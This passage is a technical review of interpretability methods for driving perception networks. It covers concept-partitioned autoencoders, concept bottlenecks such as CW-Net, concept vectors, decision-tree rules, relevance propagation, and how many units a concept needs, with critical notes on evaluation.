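Plebe and Da Lio also measured how steady the latent vectors are. For each entry, they took the average squared change from one frame to the next, divided it by the entry's variance over the whole dataset, and averaged the results over the 128 entries. The score is 0 if the vectors never change between neighbouring frames and about 2 if the frames are unrelated. The first version scored 0.297 and the temporal version 0.180, which correspond to average correlations between neighbouring frames of roughly 0.85 and 0.91. A plain autoencoder without reserved entries scored 0.299, so reserving entries made almost no difference to steadiness.

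A second measure, the error when a linear formula predicts an entry from the two previous latent vectors, fell from 0.189 to 0.077. Some improvement was to be expected, because the temporal version's training directly rewards predictable vectors. Both figures are averages over all 128 entries, 96 of which have no assigned concept, so they are weak evidence about the car entries.

### Forecasting from latent vectors

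Because the latent vectors are compact, training a separate forecasting network of about 600,000 parameters took little compute. The network receives the vectors of eight frames and predicts those of the next four, which cover 0.8 seconds of driving. The decoders then turn the predictions into masks.

| | Current frame | 0.2 s ahead | 0.4 s ahead | 0.6 s ahead | 0.8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
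| Cars (IoU) | 0.799 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.632 | 0.593 |
| Lane markings (IoU) | 0.706 | 0.527 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.478 |

From the current frame to the last forecast, 0.8 seconds ahead, the lane score falls by 32% and the car score by 26%. Plebe and Da Lio compare only the first forecast with the fourth, between which the car score falls by 16% and the lane score by 9%. They attribute the difference to lane markings changing more smoothly than cars, which can suddenly change course. But their comparison leaves out the drop between the current frame and the first forecast, where most of the loss for lane markings occurs. The forecasts seem to misplace the thin lines from the start and then get only slightly worse.

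These scores are hard to judge without a simple baseline that repeats the latest masks unchanged. Such a baseline could do quite well over 0.2 seconds, but Plebe and Da Lio don't report one. Their examples do suggest that the network forecasts more than a frozen scene. It correctly predicted overtaking on both sides. In a city sequence where a car was crossing in front of a pedestrian crossing, it predicted that the camera car would stay where it was. In a dark sequence with a crossing, where the other cars were driving in the same direction, it predicted that the camera car would carry on. Plebe and Da Lio also fed the network's forecasts back into it nine times and still got plausible roads, though they judged these only by eye.

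### Why 16?

The 2020 paper covers only the group size given in its title. Plebe trains the first version with seven different group sizes, always keeping the total at 128 entries.

| Entries reserved for each concept | Cars (IoU) | Lane markings (IoU) | Entries left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.781 | 0.646 | 32 |
| 32 | 0.777 | 0.633 | 64 |
| 24 | 0.771 | 0.644 | 80 |
| 16 | 0.770 | 0.628 | 96 |
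| 12 | 0.754 | 0.614 | 104 |
| 8 | 0.719 | 0.597 | 112 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.512 | 120 |

Enlarging the group from 16 to 48 entries raises scores by only about 0.01 for cars and 0.02 for lane markings, while shrinking it to four lowers them by 0.15 and 0.12. Plebe chose 16 as the smallest size without a severe drop. She preferred a small group because it forces the encoder to keep only the essentials and leaves room for further concepts, such as pedestrians and bicycles. Eight concepts of 16 entries each would fill all 128.

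Going from 16 entries down to 12 lowers the scores by less than 0.02, so 16 is not a sharp threshold. The scores also don't rise steadily with size, since 24 entries did better on lane markings than 32. Plebe gives only one score per size, and that reversal suggests that differences of about 0.01 may come from chance in training. The table suggests that somewhere between 8 and 16 entries is enough for most of the accuracy this network can achieve.

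The number of entries needed also depends on what they must represent. These 16 have to describe the outline of every visible car so that the decoder can draw it pixel by pixel. Detecting only whether there is a car ahead might take far fewer entries, and estimating each car's speed might take more.

### Which frames the scores cover

Plebe and Da Lio trained and tested their network on SYNTHIA, a collection of about 100,000 frames rendered with a game engine. They assigned 70% of the frames to training, 25% to validation and 5% to testing. But they state that their scores cover the whole dataset, which would mean the network had trained on most of the scored frames. Plebe gives the same scores to four decimal places but describes them as test-set results, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

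The thesis version would be more reassuring, but still not conclusive. According to Plebe, SYNTHIA contains five sets of driving sequences, each with about ten recordings of the same track under different traffic, weather, seasons and times of day. She assigned whole recordings at random, so a 5% test set would contain only two or three of them, and the network would almost certainly have trained on the same tracks in other conditions. The lane scores are even less reliable than the car scores, because the lane markings presumably stay the same between recordings of a track while the traffic changes, so the network could have learned where the markings are on that road.

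Plebe also used these figures to choose the design. In her comparisons of group sizes and of learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights), the scores for the chosen settings are identical to the final results. A learning rate five times higher would have raised the lane score to 0.660 and lowered the car score to 0.739. She reasonably put cars first, because missing a vehicle is more dangerous than missing a line. But choosing settings on the same frames used for the final evaluation tends to make the final scores a little too high.

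Comparisons between versions are more reliable than the scores themselves, because all versions had the same advantage. But all the results come from computer-generated images, so an IoU of 0.799 on rendered cars does not predict the score on real footage, such as video shot through a wet windscreen. Plebe and colleagues chose SYNTHIA because it was one of the few large datasets with labelled lane markings. As next steps, they name testing on the real recordings of BDD100K and adding concepts for pedestrians and bicycles.

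### The same road in four lights

The most direct evidence on selectivity comes from Plebe and Da Lio, who plotted all 128 entries for each of four images of one scene under different lighting. The cars and lane markings were nearly the same in all four, so the reserved entries should hardly have changed.

In the first version, the car entries changed considerably, so they evidently carried information about the light as well, even though the car decoder could draw good masks from them. A decoder can learn to ignore such variation, but an alarm that triggers when one of those entries passes a fixed threshold might go off at dusk when no car is present.

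In the temporal version, the car and lane entries barely moved, and only a few of the free entries changed. Plebe concludes in the thesis that organising the vector by concept and also training it to be steady over time gives more robust and better separated representations. One scene without any measurement is weak support for this conclusion. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Each SYNTHIA recording has its own lighting conditions, so an entry that tracked only the light would be almost perfectly steady from frame to frame, and the temporal training wouldn't penalise it. Predicting the movement of cars may take up the capacity that lighting used before, but neither the paper nor the thesis tests this.

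### Layers in which every unit has a concept

The partitioned autoencoder assigns meanings to groups of units and leaves three quarters of its latent vector without assigned meanings. A *concept bottleneck* is stricter because each unit in one layer has its own concept, learned from labels, and the later layers receive only that layer's activations. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) brought the idea to driving with a model that predicts control commands from a layer of human-readable concepts.

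A bottleneck guarantees that every decision passes through the named units, but not that those units carry only what their names describe. Suppose a unit for "close to cyclist" outputs 0.90 beside a cyclist on a dry road and 0.94 on a wet one. Both values count as a correct "yes", but a later layer can use the difference to brake earlier on the wet road. This is *concept leakage*, in which concept units pass on information beyond their concepts. The driver would read "close to cyclist" and not learn that the wet road had affected the braking.

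Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have put a layer of this kind, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), into a real car. They described it in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that they insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing learned planner, which turns camera and lidar data into a path. CW-Net translates the planner's internal activations into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose the path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and also trained it to imitate the original planner's driving. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Tomov works at Motional and helped to lead the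 research.

The team tested the system with a safety driver on a private track and, according to Tomov, on public roads around Las Vegas. It used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no vehicle.

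In another test the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. An emergency braking system was stopping the car, and according to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. Once the driver knew this, they could slow down or take over earlier. In larger online studies with scenes from Las Vegas, the explanations also helped non-experts predict significantly better what the car would do.

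Better predictions are useful, and few methods for inspecting hidden units have evidence of this kind, but they do not directly test the explanations. Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concepts. That holds for the path from the concepts to the decision, but leakage could still make a label incomplete. The explanations also describe the planner with CW-Net inside it, so they apply to the original planner only as far as the imitation is accurate. Even if the two planners drive similarly on average, they could still disagree in the rare situations where a driver most needs an explanation.

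## Finding the units that carry a concept

Engineers can reserve units for cars or insert a layer of named concepts only if they control the network's training. With a finished object detector, they have to search the existing units. Network Dissection scores each unit separately against labelled masks, so it can miss a concept that several units carry together. Three other methods can find such groups. The concept-vector method fits a weighted sum of units to labelled masks, Feature-Guided Analysis learns if-then rules from activations, and Concept Relevance Propagation traces one of the network's outputs back to the units that produced it. These methods can pick different units from the same layer because they measure different things.

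### Fitting weights to a mask

In a convolutional layer, summing the units' activation maps with a concept vector's weights gives a single map. For the concept "car", this map should be high where there is a car and low elsewhere. An engineer can find the weights without changing the trained network, by choosing a layer and using images with masks of the concept.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, build on Net2Vec, an earlier method that fits one vector to a whole collection of images. The fit works like this:

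1. Run an image through the network and record the layer's activation maps.
2. Multiply each map by its weight, add them up, and rescale both the sum and the labelled mask to 100 by 100 pixels.
3. Convert each value of the sum to a number *s* between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly it marks the pixel as car.
4. Compare the result with the mask, adjust the weights and repeat. The weights start at zero, and the fit runs for 50 rounds.

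The comparison averages a score over all pixels:

```
car pixel:    α × s
other pixel:  (1 − α) × (1 − s)
```

Here α is the share of the image that is not car. If the car covers 5% of the image, α is 0.95, and each car pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. A perfect map then scores 0.095, while a map that marks nothing or everything scores half that, 0.0475. Mikriukov and colleagues use the full correction rather than its fourth root, as Plebe and Da Lio do, and the full correction may make the fit more tolerant of marks around the edge of a car. They print the formula as a loss to be minimised, but minimising it would produce the reverse of the mask, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

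The weights rank the units. Units with large positive weights help most to mark the car, and units with large negative weights help to rule out the background. A variant of Net2Vec produces a short list by keeping the largest few weights and setting the rest to zero.

Ranking units by raw weight can be misleading when their activations have different ranges. A unit with activations around 10 and a weight of 0.3 adds 3 to the sum, while a unit with activations around 0.5 and a weight of 2 adds only 1. Multiplying each weight by the unit's typical activation before ranking fixes this. Redundant units are a harder problem. If two units have nearly identical activation maps, the fit can put the weight on either one or divide it between them, and the combined map will look the same. A second fit on other images might therefore produce an equally good mask from a different list of units.

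*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023), from the car-parts maker Continental, treats stability as a condition for using concept representations in safety work. It proposes a stability measure for object detectors that combines the consistency of a concept's representations with their separation from those of other concepts. It also examines how stability depends on the number of training images, the size of the network and how abstract the concept is. An engineer can run a simpler check by fitting the concept vector several times on different halves of the images and keeping only the units that rank highly each time.

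### One vector per image

Using a single vector for "car" means assuming that the network represents all cars in roughly the same way. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting a separate vector to each image and grouping similar vectors. Their clustering method starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges groups, keeping the variation within each group small. They studied six general image networks, including object detectors, but no driving models.

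In several networks, the car vectors fell into groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand where to cut the hierarchy into groups, so the number three has no special significance, but the variation is real and can affect which units are chosen. In their tests, fitting one vector to as few as 50 to 100 images averaged out the smaller variants. An engineer who picks the top units from such a vector might get good units for near cars but poor ones for distant ones.

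The same clustering can show where a network represents different concepts similarly. Mikriukov and colleagues pool the vectors of several concepts, cluster them, and calculate each cluster's *purity*, the share of its vectors that belong to its most common concept. A cluster with six car vectors, three truck vectors and one bus vector has a purity of 0.6. In an early layer of DETR, an object detector, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, and one cluster mixed bicycles with motorcycles. Units chosen for "car" in that layer would probably also respond to some trucks. However, some of the overlap comes from the labels. If annotators label the same vehicle both "car" and "truck", the two masks are almost identical and so are the vectors.

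A vector fitted to one image also depends on the background. Units for fluffy texture can help separate a cat from a sofa, but they no longer help if there is a dog on the sofa too. For a car in front of a hedge, a unit that responds to leaves could get a large negative weight, though it has nothing to do with cars in general. Averaging the vectors within a cluster reduces this effect and gives a vector that works on new images.

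### Reading rules off a decision tree

Feature-Guided Analysis uses one label per image, marking whether the concept is present, so it doesn't need masks. It records the layer's activations for every image, then fits a *decision tree*, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single activations. At each step, the fitting procedure selects the activation and threshold that best separate the images with the concept from those without it.

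The output is a set of rules. *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components* (Formica, Bombarda and colleagues, 2026), which uses the method to decide which units to keep when shrinking a network, gives an example tree for "equine". One of its rules is that an equine is present if unit 12 is at most 1.65 and unit 543 is at most 3.21. Both conditions require low activations, so neither unit has to respond to horses. A rule can therefore include units that carry other concepts. Unit 12, for instance, might respond to metal, and its low activation would be evidence for an equine because it rules out cars and planes.

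For "car", an invented tree might look like this, with 100 training images that contain a car and 100 that don't:

```
                                 with car   without
all images                          100       100
  unit 7 above 2.0                   70        20
    unit 31 at most 1.5              60         0    pure
    unit 31 above 1.5                10        20    mixed
  unit 7 at most 2.0                 30        80
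    unit 18 above 0.9                20         0    pure
    unit 18 at most 0.9              10        80    mixed
```

The end points of the tree are its leaves. A leaf is *pure* if its images either all contain a car or all lack one, and the method discards the mixed leaves. That leaves two rules:

- If unit 7 is above 2.0 and unit 31 is at most 1.5, there is a car. This rule covers 60 of the 100 images with cars, a recall of 60%.
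- If unit 7 is at most 2.0 and unit 18 is above 0.9, there is a car. This rule has a recall of 20%.

The rules give no answer for the other 120 images. The original version of the method keeps only the rule that covers the most training images. The method only produces rules with 100% precision on the training images, so a rule's quality can only be judged on new images.

### Runways and city streets

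The researchers who introduced Feature-Guided Analysis tried it on two networks. TaxiNet tracks the centre line of an airport runway, and YOLOv4-Tiny is an object detector that they trained for autonomous driving. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study, reprint the results, including these figures for new images:

| Network | Concept | Precision | Recall | Conditions in the rule |
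|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Centre line present | 93% | 100% | 4 |
| TaxiNet | Centre line absent | 100% | 12% | 2 |
| TaxiNet | Shadow present | 100% | 69% | 3 |
| TaxiNet | Average of 12 rules | 77% | 62% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Vehicle present | 91% | 59% | 20 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Vehicle absent | 69% | 31% | 11 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian present | 70% | 35% | 25 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian absent | 77% | 22% | 14 |
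| YOLOv4-Tiny | Average of 8 rules | 74% | 32% | 18.1 |

The rules are short, but those for street scenes are not accurate enough for a warning system. The pedestrian rule misses about two thirds of the images that contain a pedestrian, and three in ten of its detections are wrong. The vehicle rule looks better, but its precision depends on how common vehicles are. If nine in ten street images contained a vehicle, labeling every image "vehicle" would give 90% precision without using any units.

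Precision fell from 100% in training partly because there were so many activations to choose from. The street rules came from a single layer with 798,720 activations and only 2,000 images, and with so many candidates, some will separate a few dozen images by chance. The 798,720 must count each location in each activation map separately, so a condition in these rules concerns one spot in one map, whereas a concept vector weights the whole map. A rule that depends on a few such spots could fail when the same car appears elsewhere in the picture. For TaxiNet, the problem was instead a shortage of labelled images, with only 450 in total. Just five training images satisfied its rule for "no skid marks", and the rule's precision on new images was zero.

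### Testing the method again

Formica, Gregis and colleagues could not repeat either case study because the runway data belong to Boeing and neither the retrained object detector nor the original code is public. They reimplemented the method and applied it to networks that classify handwritten digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average precision was above 99% for both, and recall was 60% for the digits and 46% for the lymphomas.

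This high precision is little evidence of how well a rule would identify a road-scene concept such as "parked vehicle" in the middle of an object detector, because the rules tested here had help that such a rule would lack. The concepts were the classes that the networks had learned to output, or combinations of them, and the layers were close to the output. For six of the ten digits, the best rule begins with the network's own output score for that digit; the rule for "3" first requires that score to exceed 7.00. The lymphoma labels also came partly from a network. The data set labels whole slides but not the small patches cut from them, so the researchers kept only patches that a network from an earlier study had classified with a score above 95%, and used its classifications as the labels.

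The replication does show how much a rule's recall depends on the network. Two other digit classifiers reached 76% and 82% instead of 60%. Formica and colleagues compared five versions of a lymphoma classifier, each trained on a different part of the data, and found that average recall ranged from 67% to 90%. A set of rules, like a list of labelled units, therefore needs checking again after each retraining.

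*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) improves recall by joining several rules with "or". Each image ends up in only one leaf of the tree, so no two rules cover the same image and their recalls add up. In the car tree above, the two rules together reach 60% + 20% = 80% recall. False alarms add up too, and rules further down the list usually cover fewer training images, so there is less evidence for each.

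Formica, Zanenga and colleagues compare three ways to choose how many rules to use: taking a fixed number, adding rules until training recall passes a chosen level, and taking every rule with above-average recall. With ten rules, recall on new images rose from 60% to 85% for a digit classifier and from 54% to 85% for a lymphoma classifier, while precision fell by less than one percentage point. They did not test road images, where single rules were much less precise.

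The ensembles also become long. In the digit classifier, the best single rules had about 20 conditions on average, while ensembles built to reach 95% training recall had about 780. The hidden layer in that network has only 128 units, so an ensemble of that length averages at least six conditions per unit and may well include the entire layer. It can still detect the concept, but an engineer can no longer use it to identify a few units to watch.

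### Tracing an output back

Concept vectors and decision trees don't account for how the network uses a unit's activation afterwards. Concept Relevance Propagation instead starts from one output of a trained network for a given image, such as the "car" score of a particular box. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, adapted the method from classifiers to networks that output masks or boxes.

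The method first treats the chosen output score as a quantity of *relevance* and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

```
                       contribution of A to B
relevance from B to A = ---------------------- × relevance of B
                       all contributions to B
```

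If unit B has a relevance of 6 and received 4 from one unit and 2 from another, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. A unit's total relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the units it feeds into. For a convolutional unit, the total is also summed over all locations in its map. Ranking the units by this total shows which ones contributed most to the score.

The steps so far are those of an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation. Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter at one layer, where it keeps the relevance of a single unit and sets that of all the others to zero before continuing down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the score through that unit. To name the unit, a person looks at the images in which it was most relevant. For a segmentation network, the process starts from all the pixels that the network assigned to a class,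 or from some of them, such as those on the wheels of a bus.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the rankings on four networks, one of which segments city street scenes. For 100 predictions per network, they set units to zero in order of relevance, then in order of activation, and measured how quickly the output fell each time. The output fell faster with relevance in all four networks. On their scale, where higher is better, the street network scored between 4.2 and 4.5 with relevance, depending on the variant, and 2.8 with activation. This makes sense in a crowded scene, where a unit that responds strongly to a pedestrian contributes little to the box around a car.

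Relevance was also concentrated in fewer units than activation. In the street network, between 22% and 27% of the units accounted for 80% of the total relevance, compared with 61% for activation. A person would still have many units to inspect.

The division step can make the results noisy. If a unit received contributions of 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 100 and −99. Several variants of the rule dampen this effect. The variant that did best in most of the removal tests also gave noisier results than the others. In one network, DeepLabV3+, two simpler methods based on gradients (how much the output changes with a small change in each activation) did better than every variant. Because the variants rank units differently, an engineer should check whether the top units stay the same under a second variant.

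Missed objects are harder to trace because there is no detection to start from. If a detector misses a pedestrian, one could trace back from a box that scored too low to be reported, but only if such a box exists. Even without one, a concept vector can show whether the layer contained information about the pedestrian.

### Dogs behind frisbees

Because each heatmap is specific to one unit and one object, the heatmaps can show when a network relies on the background. Dreyer and colleagues calculate a *context score* for each unit, which is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or mask. A score near 1 means the unit contributes to the detection mainly through the object's surroundings.

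In YOLOv6, a detector trained on everyday photographs, units for dog features contributed to the detection of frisbees. When the dog was removed from one picture and the gap filled in, the detector missed the frisbee. Setting the dog units to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one, so these units carry some of the dog's influence. Unless the frisbee's score was already close to the cut-off, a 6% drop is too small to explain the miss, which suggests that other units carry some of the influence too.

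Surfboards and people gave a similar result. Removing person units affected surfboard detection more than removing surfboard units affected person detection. In some pictures, removing just three background units made the detector miss the surfboard. Only 5% of people in the training data appear with a surfboard, but 97% of surfboards appear with a person, so the detector had hardly any examples of a surfboard alone to learn from.

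Roads have many such regularities. Pedestrians often appear near crossings, and cars nearly always appear on tarmac. A driving network could learn to rely on a crossing to detect a pedestrian, and then be worse at detecting someone who steps out between parked cars. Dreyer and colleagues' background examples do not come from road scenes, so this possibility still needs testing.

A unit's role can also differ between classes. One YOLOv6 unit for wavy texture contributed to detecting beds through their blankets, birds through their feathers and boats through the water around them. Because this unit responds to the background for boats but to part of the object for birds, a label such as "background unit" needs to name the class as well.

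### One layer, three answers

A hypothetical layer with three units shows how far the methods can disagree. Unit 1 responds to painted bodywork, unit 2 to tarmac and unit 3 to tyres. The table gives each unit's highest activation in six training images. The detector calculates its car score as 0.5 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 3 and reports a car if the score exceeds 1.4. This rule classifies all six images correctly.

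| Image | Car present | Unit 1: bodywork | Unit 2: tarmac | Unit 3: tyres | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a street | yes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.40 |
| Distant car on a street | yes | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Car park | yes | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.00 |
| Tram at a platform | no | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| Bicycle on grass | no | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| Beach | no | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

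A concept vector has to mark the car's pixels, most of which show bodywork. The fit might give weights of 2.0 for bodywork, 0.4 for tyres and −0.3 for tarmac, which puts unit 1 at the top. The concept vector ranks units by *readability*, or how much they help an observer locate the car.

The decision tree picks unit 2, which responds to tarmac, because the rule "unit 2 above 1.5" separates the six images perfectly. Every training image with tarmac also has a car. No threshold on unit 1, which responds to bodywork, separates the images, because the tram activates it more than two of the cars do. No threshold on the tyre unit works either, because the bicycle also has tyres. The tree selects units by *co-occurrence*, or how well their activations match the label across the training images.

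Relevance propagation ranks units by their *contribution* to an output, and here it selects unit 3. For the car on a street, tyres contribute 2.4 of the 3.4 points, bodywork contributes 1.0 and tarmac contributes nothing.

Watching unit 1 shows roughly where the cars are, though the tram would also trigger an alarm. Unit 3 helps to explain why the detector reported a car, and it would be the first to examine if the detector started to mistake bicycles for cars. Unit 2 is useless for both purposes. On an empty road its activation might be 3.0, and the rule would report a car while the detector's own score stayed at zero. Adding a few pictures of empty roads to the training images would eliminate the tarmac rule and force the tree to use other units. With Feature-Guided Analysis, the pictures without cars therefore need to be chosen as carefully as the pictures with cars.

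## How few units suffice, and what pruning shows

Concept vectors and relevance scores rank the units in a layer, but an engineer still has to decide how many of them to watch. One way to find out is to leave the network unchanged and read the concept from more and more units until the result stops improving. Another is pruning, or deleting the lower-ranked units and checking whether the network still works.

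### Compactness curves

A *compactness curve* plots a readout's accuracy on a concept against the number of units it may use. To draw one, an engineer fits a readout to the top-ranked unit and scores it on new images, then does the same with the top two units, the top three and so on. If the curve is flat after three units, the layer represents the concept compactly, but if it is still rising at 200, the concept is spread over much of the layer.

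Plebe's comparison of group sizes from 4 to 48 entries gives a curve of this kind for cars. But she trained a new network for each size, so the encoder could adapt to the limit, whereas in a finished network the units are fixed and only the readout changes.

The curve depends on the task and the decoder. Outlining a car takes more information than reporting that one is present, and a nonlinear decoder may need fewer units than a weighted sum. The curve gives only an upper limit on the number of units needed, because the top-ranked units aren't always the best small group. If the top two are near duplicates, the second adds almost nothing, and a lower-ranked unit would have helped more. A second curve, for units picked at random, provides a baseline. In a layer of several hundred units, ten random ones may already beat chance, so only the gap between the two curves can be credited to the ranking.

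### What Net2Vec found

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how accuracy depends on the number of units in general image networks, mainly AlexNet, which sorts photographs into object categories. They used the Broden images for two tasks: outlining a concept and detecting whether it is present. For outlining, they marked where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and fitted a weighted sum of these marks to the concept's mask. For presence, they averaged each unit's activation map and fitted weights to the averages. In both tasks they fitted weights to all the units in a layer, then kept the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitted new weights to those alone.

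In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, the average score levelled off at these points:

| Task | Kind of concept | Units at which accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining | Materials, parts of objects | 8 |
| Outlining | Objects | 16 |
| Outlining | Colours | 128 |
| Presence | Scenes | about 15 |
| Presence | Most other kinds | by 50 |

So these concepts typically take more than one unit but far fewer than the whole layer contains. Colours are the exception, perhaps because colour on its own is of little use for naming objects by that stage. The figures are averages over many concepts, so a single object could need far more or far fewer than 16 units. Plebe and Da Lio also chose 16, but this is a coincidence, since they trained their units for the purpose and read them with a nonlinear decoder.

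On average, combinations beat the best single unit in both tasks. In the last convolutional layer, they did at least as well for 76% of concepts when outlining them and 88% when detecting their presence. Most of the exceptions had very few example images or covered less than 1% of the picture. Of the 133 concepts whose presence the combination detected less well, 103 had at most 20 positive training images. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to overfitting, the obvious explanation when 256 weights are fitted to so few images. An engineer with only a handful of labelled pictures of something rare on the road, such as an overturned lorry, might therefore do better with one well-chosen unit.

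For materials and parts, the outlining score peaked at eight units and then fell. The best possible readout can't get worse as units are added, because any extra unit can be given a weight of zero in the weighted sum. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to less stable fitting.

The networks also used some units for more than one concept. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer outlined sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a grazing animal. A few units can therefore be enough to represent a concept even if none of them is specific to it.

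In networks trained without human labels, combining units raised outlining scores five- to sixfold over the best single unit, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels. This suggests that networks trained without labels spread each concept across more units. One of them had learned from the camera's own motion, and if training on steering has a similar effect, a driving network may need more units per concept than AlexNet does, but nobody tested that here.

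### Isolating cars with units that aren't selective

Suppose 400 image patches show 100 each of cars, buses, bicycles and low shop windows. Unit 1 responds to tyres, so it is active for cars, buses and bicycles. Unit 2 responds to glass, so it is active for cars, buses and shop windows. Unit 3 responds to low, wide shapes and is active for cars, bicycles and shop windows. For each unit, two thirds of the patches that activate it show something other than a car, but only cars activate all three units.

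To make this more realistic, suppose each unit also misses ten of the cars, and never the same ten. The readout marks a patch as a car only if all the chosen units are active. The last column gives the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall in one number:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

| Units that must all be active | Cars marked | Other patches marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
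|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 90 | 200 | 31% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Tyres, glass | 80 | 100 | 44% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Tyres, glass, low shapes | 70 | 0 | 100% | 70% | 0.82 |
| Tyres, glass, low shapes, headlights | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |

Each of the first three units excludes something the other two let through: the tyre unit excludes shop windows, the glass unit excludes bicycles, and the low-shape unit excludes buses. The headlight unit has nothing left to exclude, so adding it only makes the rule miss ten more cars. A rule that requires every unit to be active therefore works best with a certain number of units, and adding more makes it worse.

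### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when such a combination can succeed. They treat a concept as the set of examples it applies to, and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it. Several units together stand for the inputs that activate all of them. They then define three levels of success, each stricter than the last:

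- *Detection*: every example of the concept activates all the chosen units. Other things may activate them too. The tyre unit would detect cars in this sense if it didn't miss any.
- *Separation*: in addition, every other example in the data fails to activate at least one of the units.
- *Approximation*: the units fit the concept closely across the whole space of possible inputs, including regions where the data has no examples.

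The approximation can fail on objects the network has never seen. A bus lying on its side has tyres and glass and is low and wide, so it would activate all three units in the example. Those units separate cars from everything else in the collection, but the collection contains nothing like an overturned bus.

A ReLU unit in this account is active on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. One unit can separate a concept only if a single flat boundary puts all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. Otherwise, several units can each exclude a different group of nearby examples. In two dimensions, for instance, no single line isolates a concept surrounded by other examples, but three lines can form a triangle around it.

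A set of units that must all be active can separate a concept only if the concept's *convex hull* contains no other examples. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the concept's examples, and any region bounded by flat cuts that contains the examples must also contain the hull. If a layer placed nearby cars and distant cars far apart, with vans in between, no number of units that must all be active would separate cars from vans, but two groups of units joined by "or" could. Mikriukov and colleagues found that several networks represent nearby and distant cars differently, so this case may arise in practice.

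Zhang and colleagues also calculate how fast the approximation improves. For a concept with a smooth, convex shape in *r* dimensions, the part of the error that more units can remove shrinks at least as fast as

```
constant × m^(−2 / (r − 1))
```

where *m* is the number of units. In three dimensions this is proportional to 1/*m*, so doubling the units halves the bound on the error. In 11 dimensions, halving it takes 32 times as many. A handful of units may separate the examples in a test set and still fit the concept loosely everywhere else.

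In principle, combinations also let a layer represent more concepts. Sixteen units can represent at most 16 concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they form 696 different groups of one, two or three units. Most of those groups may be useless, because their units may not be active together on anything a person would name.

### Five features for a fish

Zhang and colleagues tested their account on sparse features, the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, not on a network's own units. They used 15 concepts, of which ten were ImageNet classes and five were the star ratings of text reviews. The image features came from DINOv3, a general image network, and none of the data showed road scenes.

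They compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. In the ReLU version, a feature is active whenever its score is above zero. In the Top-K version, only the *k* highest-scoring features are active for each input.

For "tench", a kind of fish, the best single ReLU feature reached an F1 of 0.446, and five features that all had to be active reached 0.768. Of the 15 concepts, 13 got their best ReLU score from several features. Yet the image network had a good single direction for tench. Zhang and colleagues picked it as an easy case because a flat boundary fitted directly to the data separated it from the other classes with the fewest errors. Five features were needed because no feature in the dictionary lay along that direction, so the number needed depends on the available units as well as the concept.

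The Top-K results show a different problem with counting units. Across both kinds of autoencoder, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K feature. But whether a Top-K feature is active depends on other features' scores as well as its own, so those features help determine which inputs it responds to. An engineer could monitor that one feature but would still need the whole dictionary to compute its value.

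As with the headlight unit, adding features could lower the score. In the sparsest dictionaries, where few features were active for each input, F1 typically fell as more features were required. A likely reason is that these features covered different parts of a concept, so few examples activated all of them.

### Pruning by concept

A readout shows what an observer can get out of a few units. Pruning is a test of whether the rest of the network can also manage with them. Formica and colleagues turned Feature-Guided Analysis, the method that learns if-then rules from activations, into a way of choosing what to delete. Their concept-based pruning works in a loop:

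1. Choose the concepts that the finished system needs.
2. Extract rules for each concept and list every unit that appears in any of them. The original method keeps one rule per concept, but here that would delete too much, so Formica and colleagues keep all the rules.
3. Delete the units that are not on the list, along with their connections.
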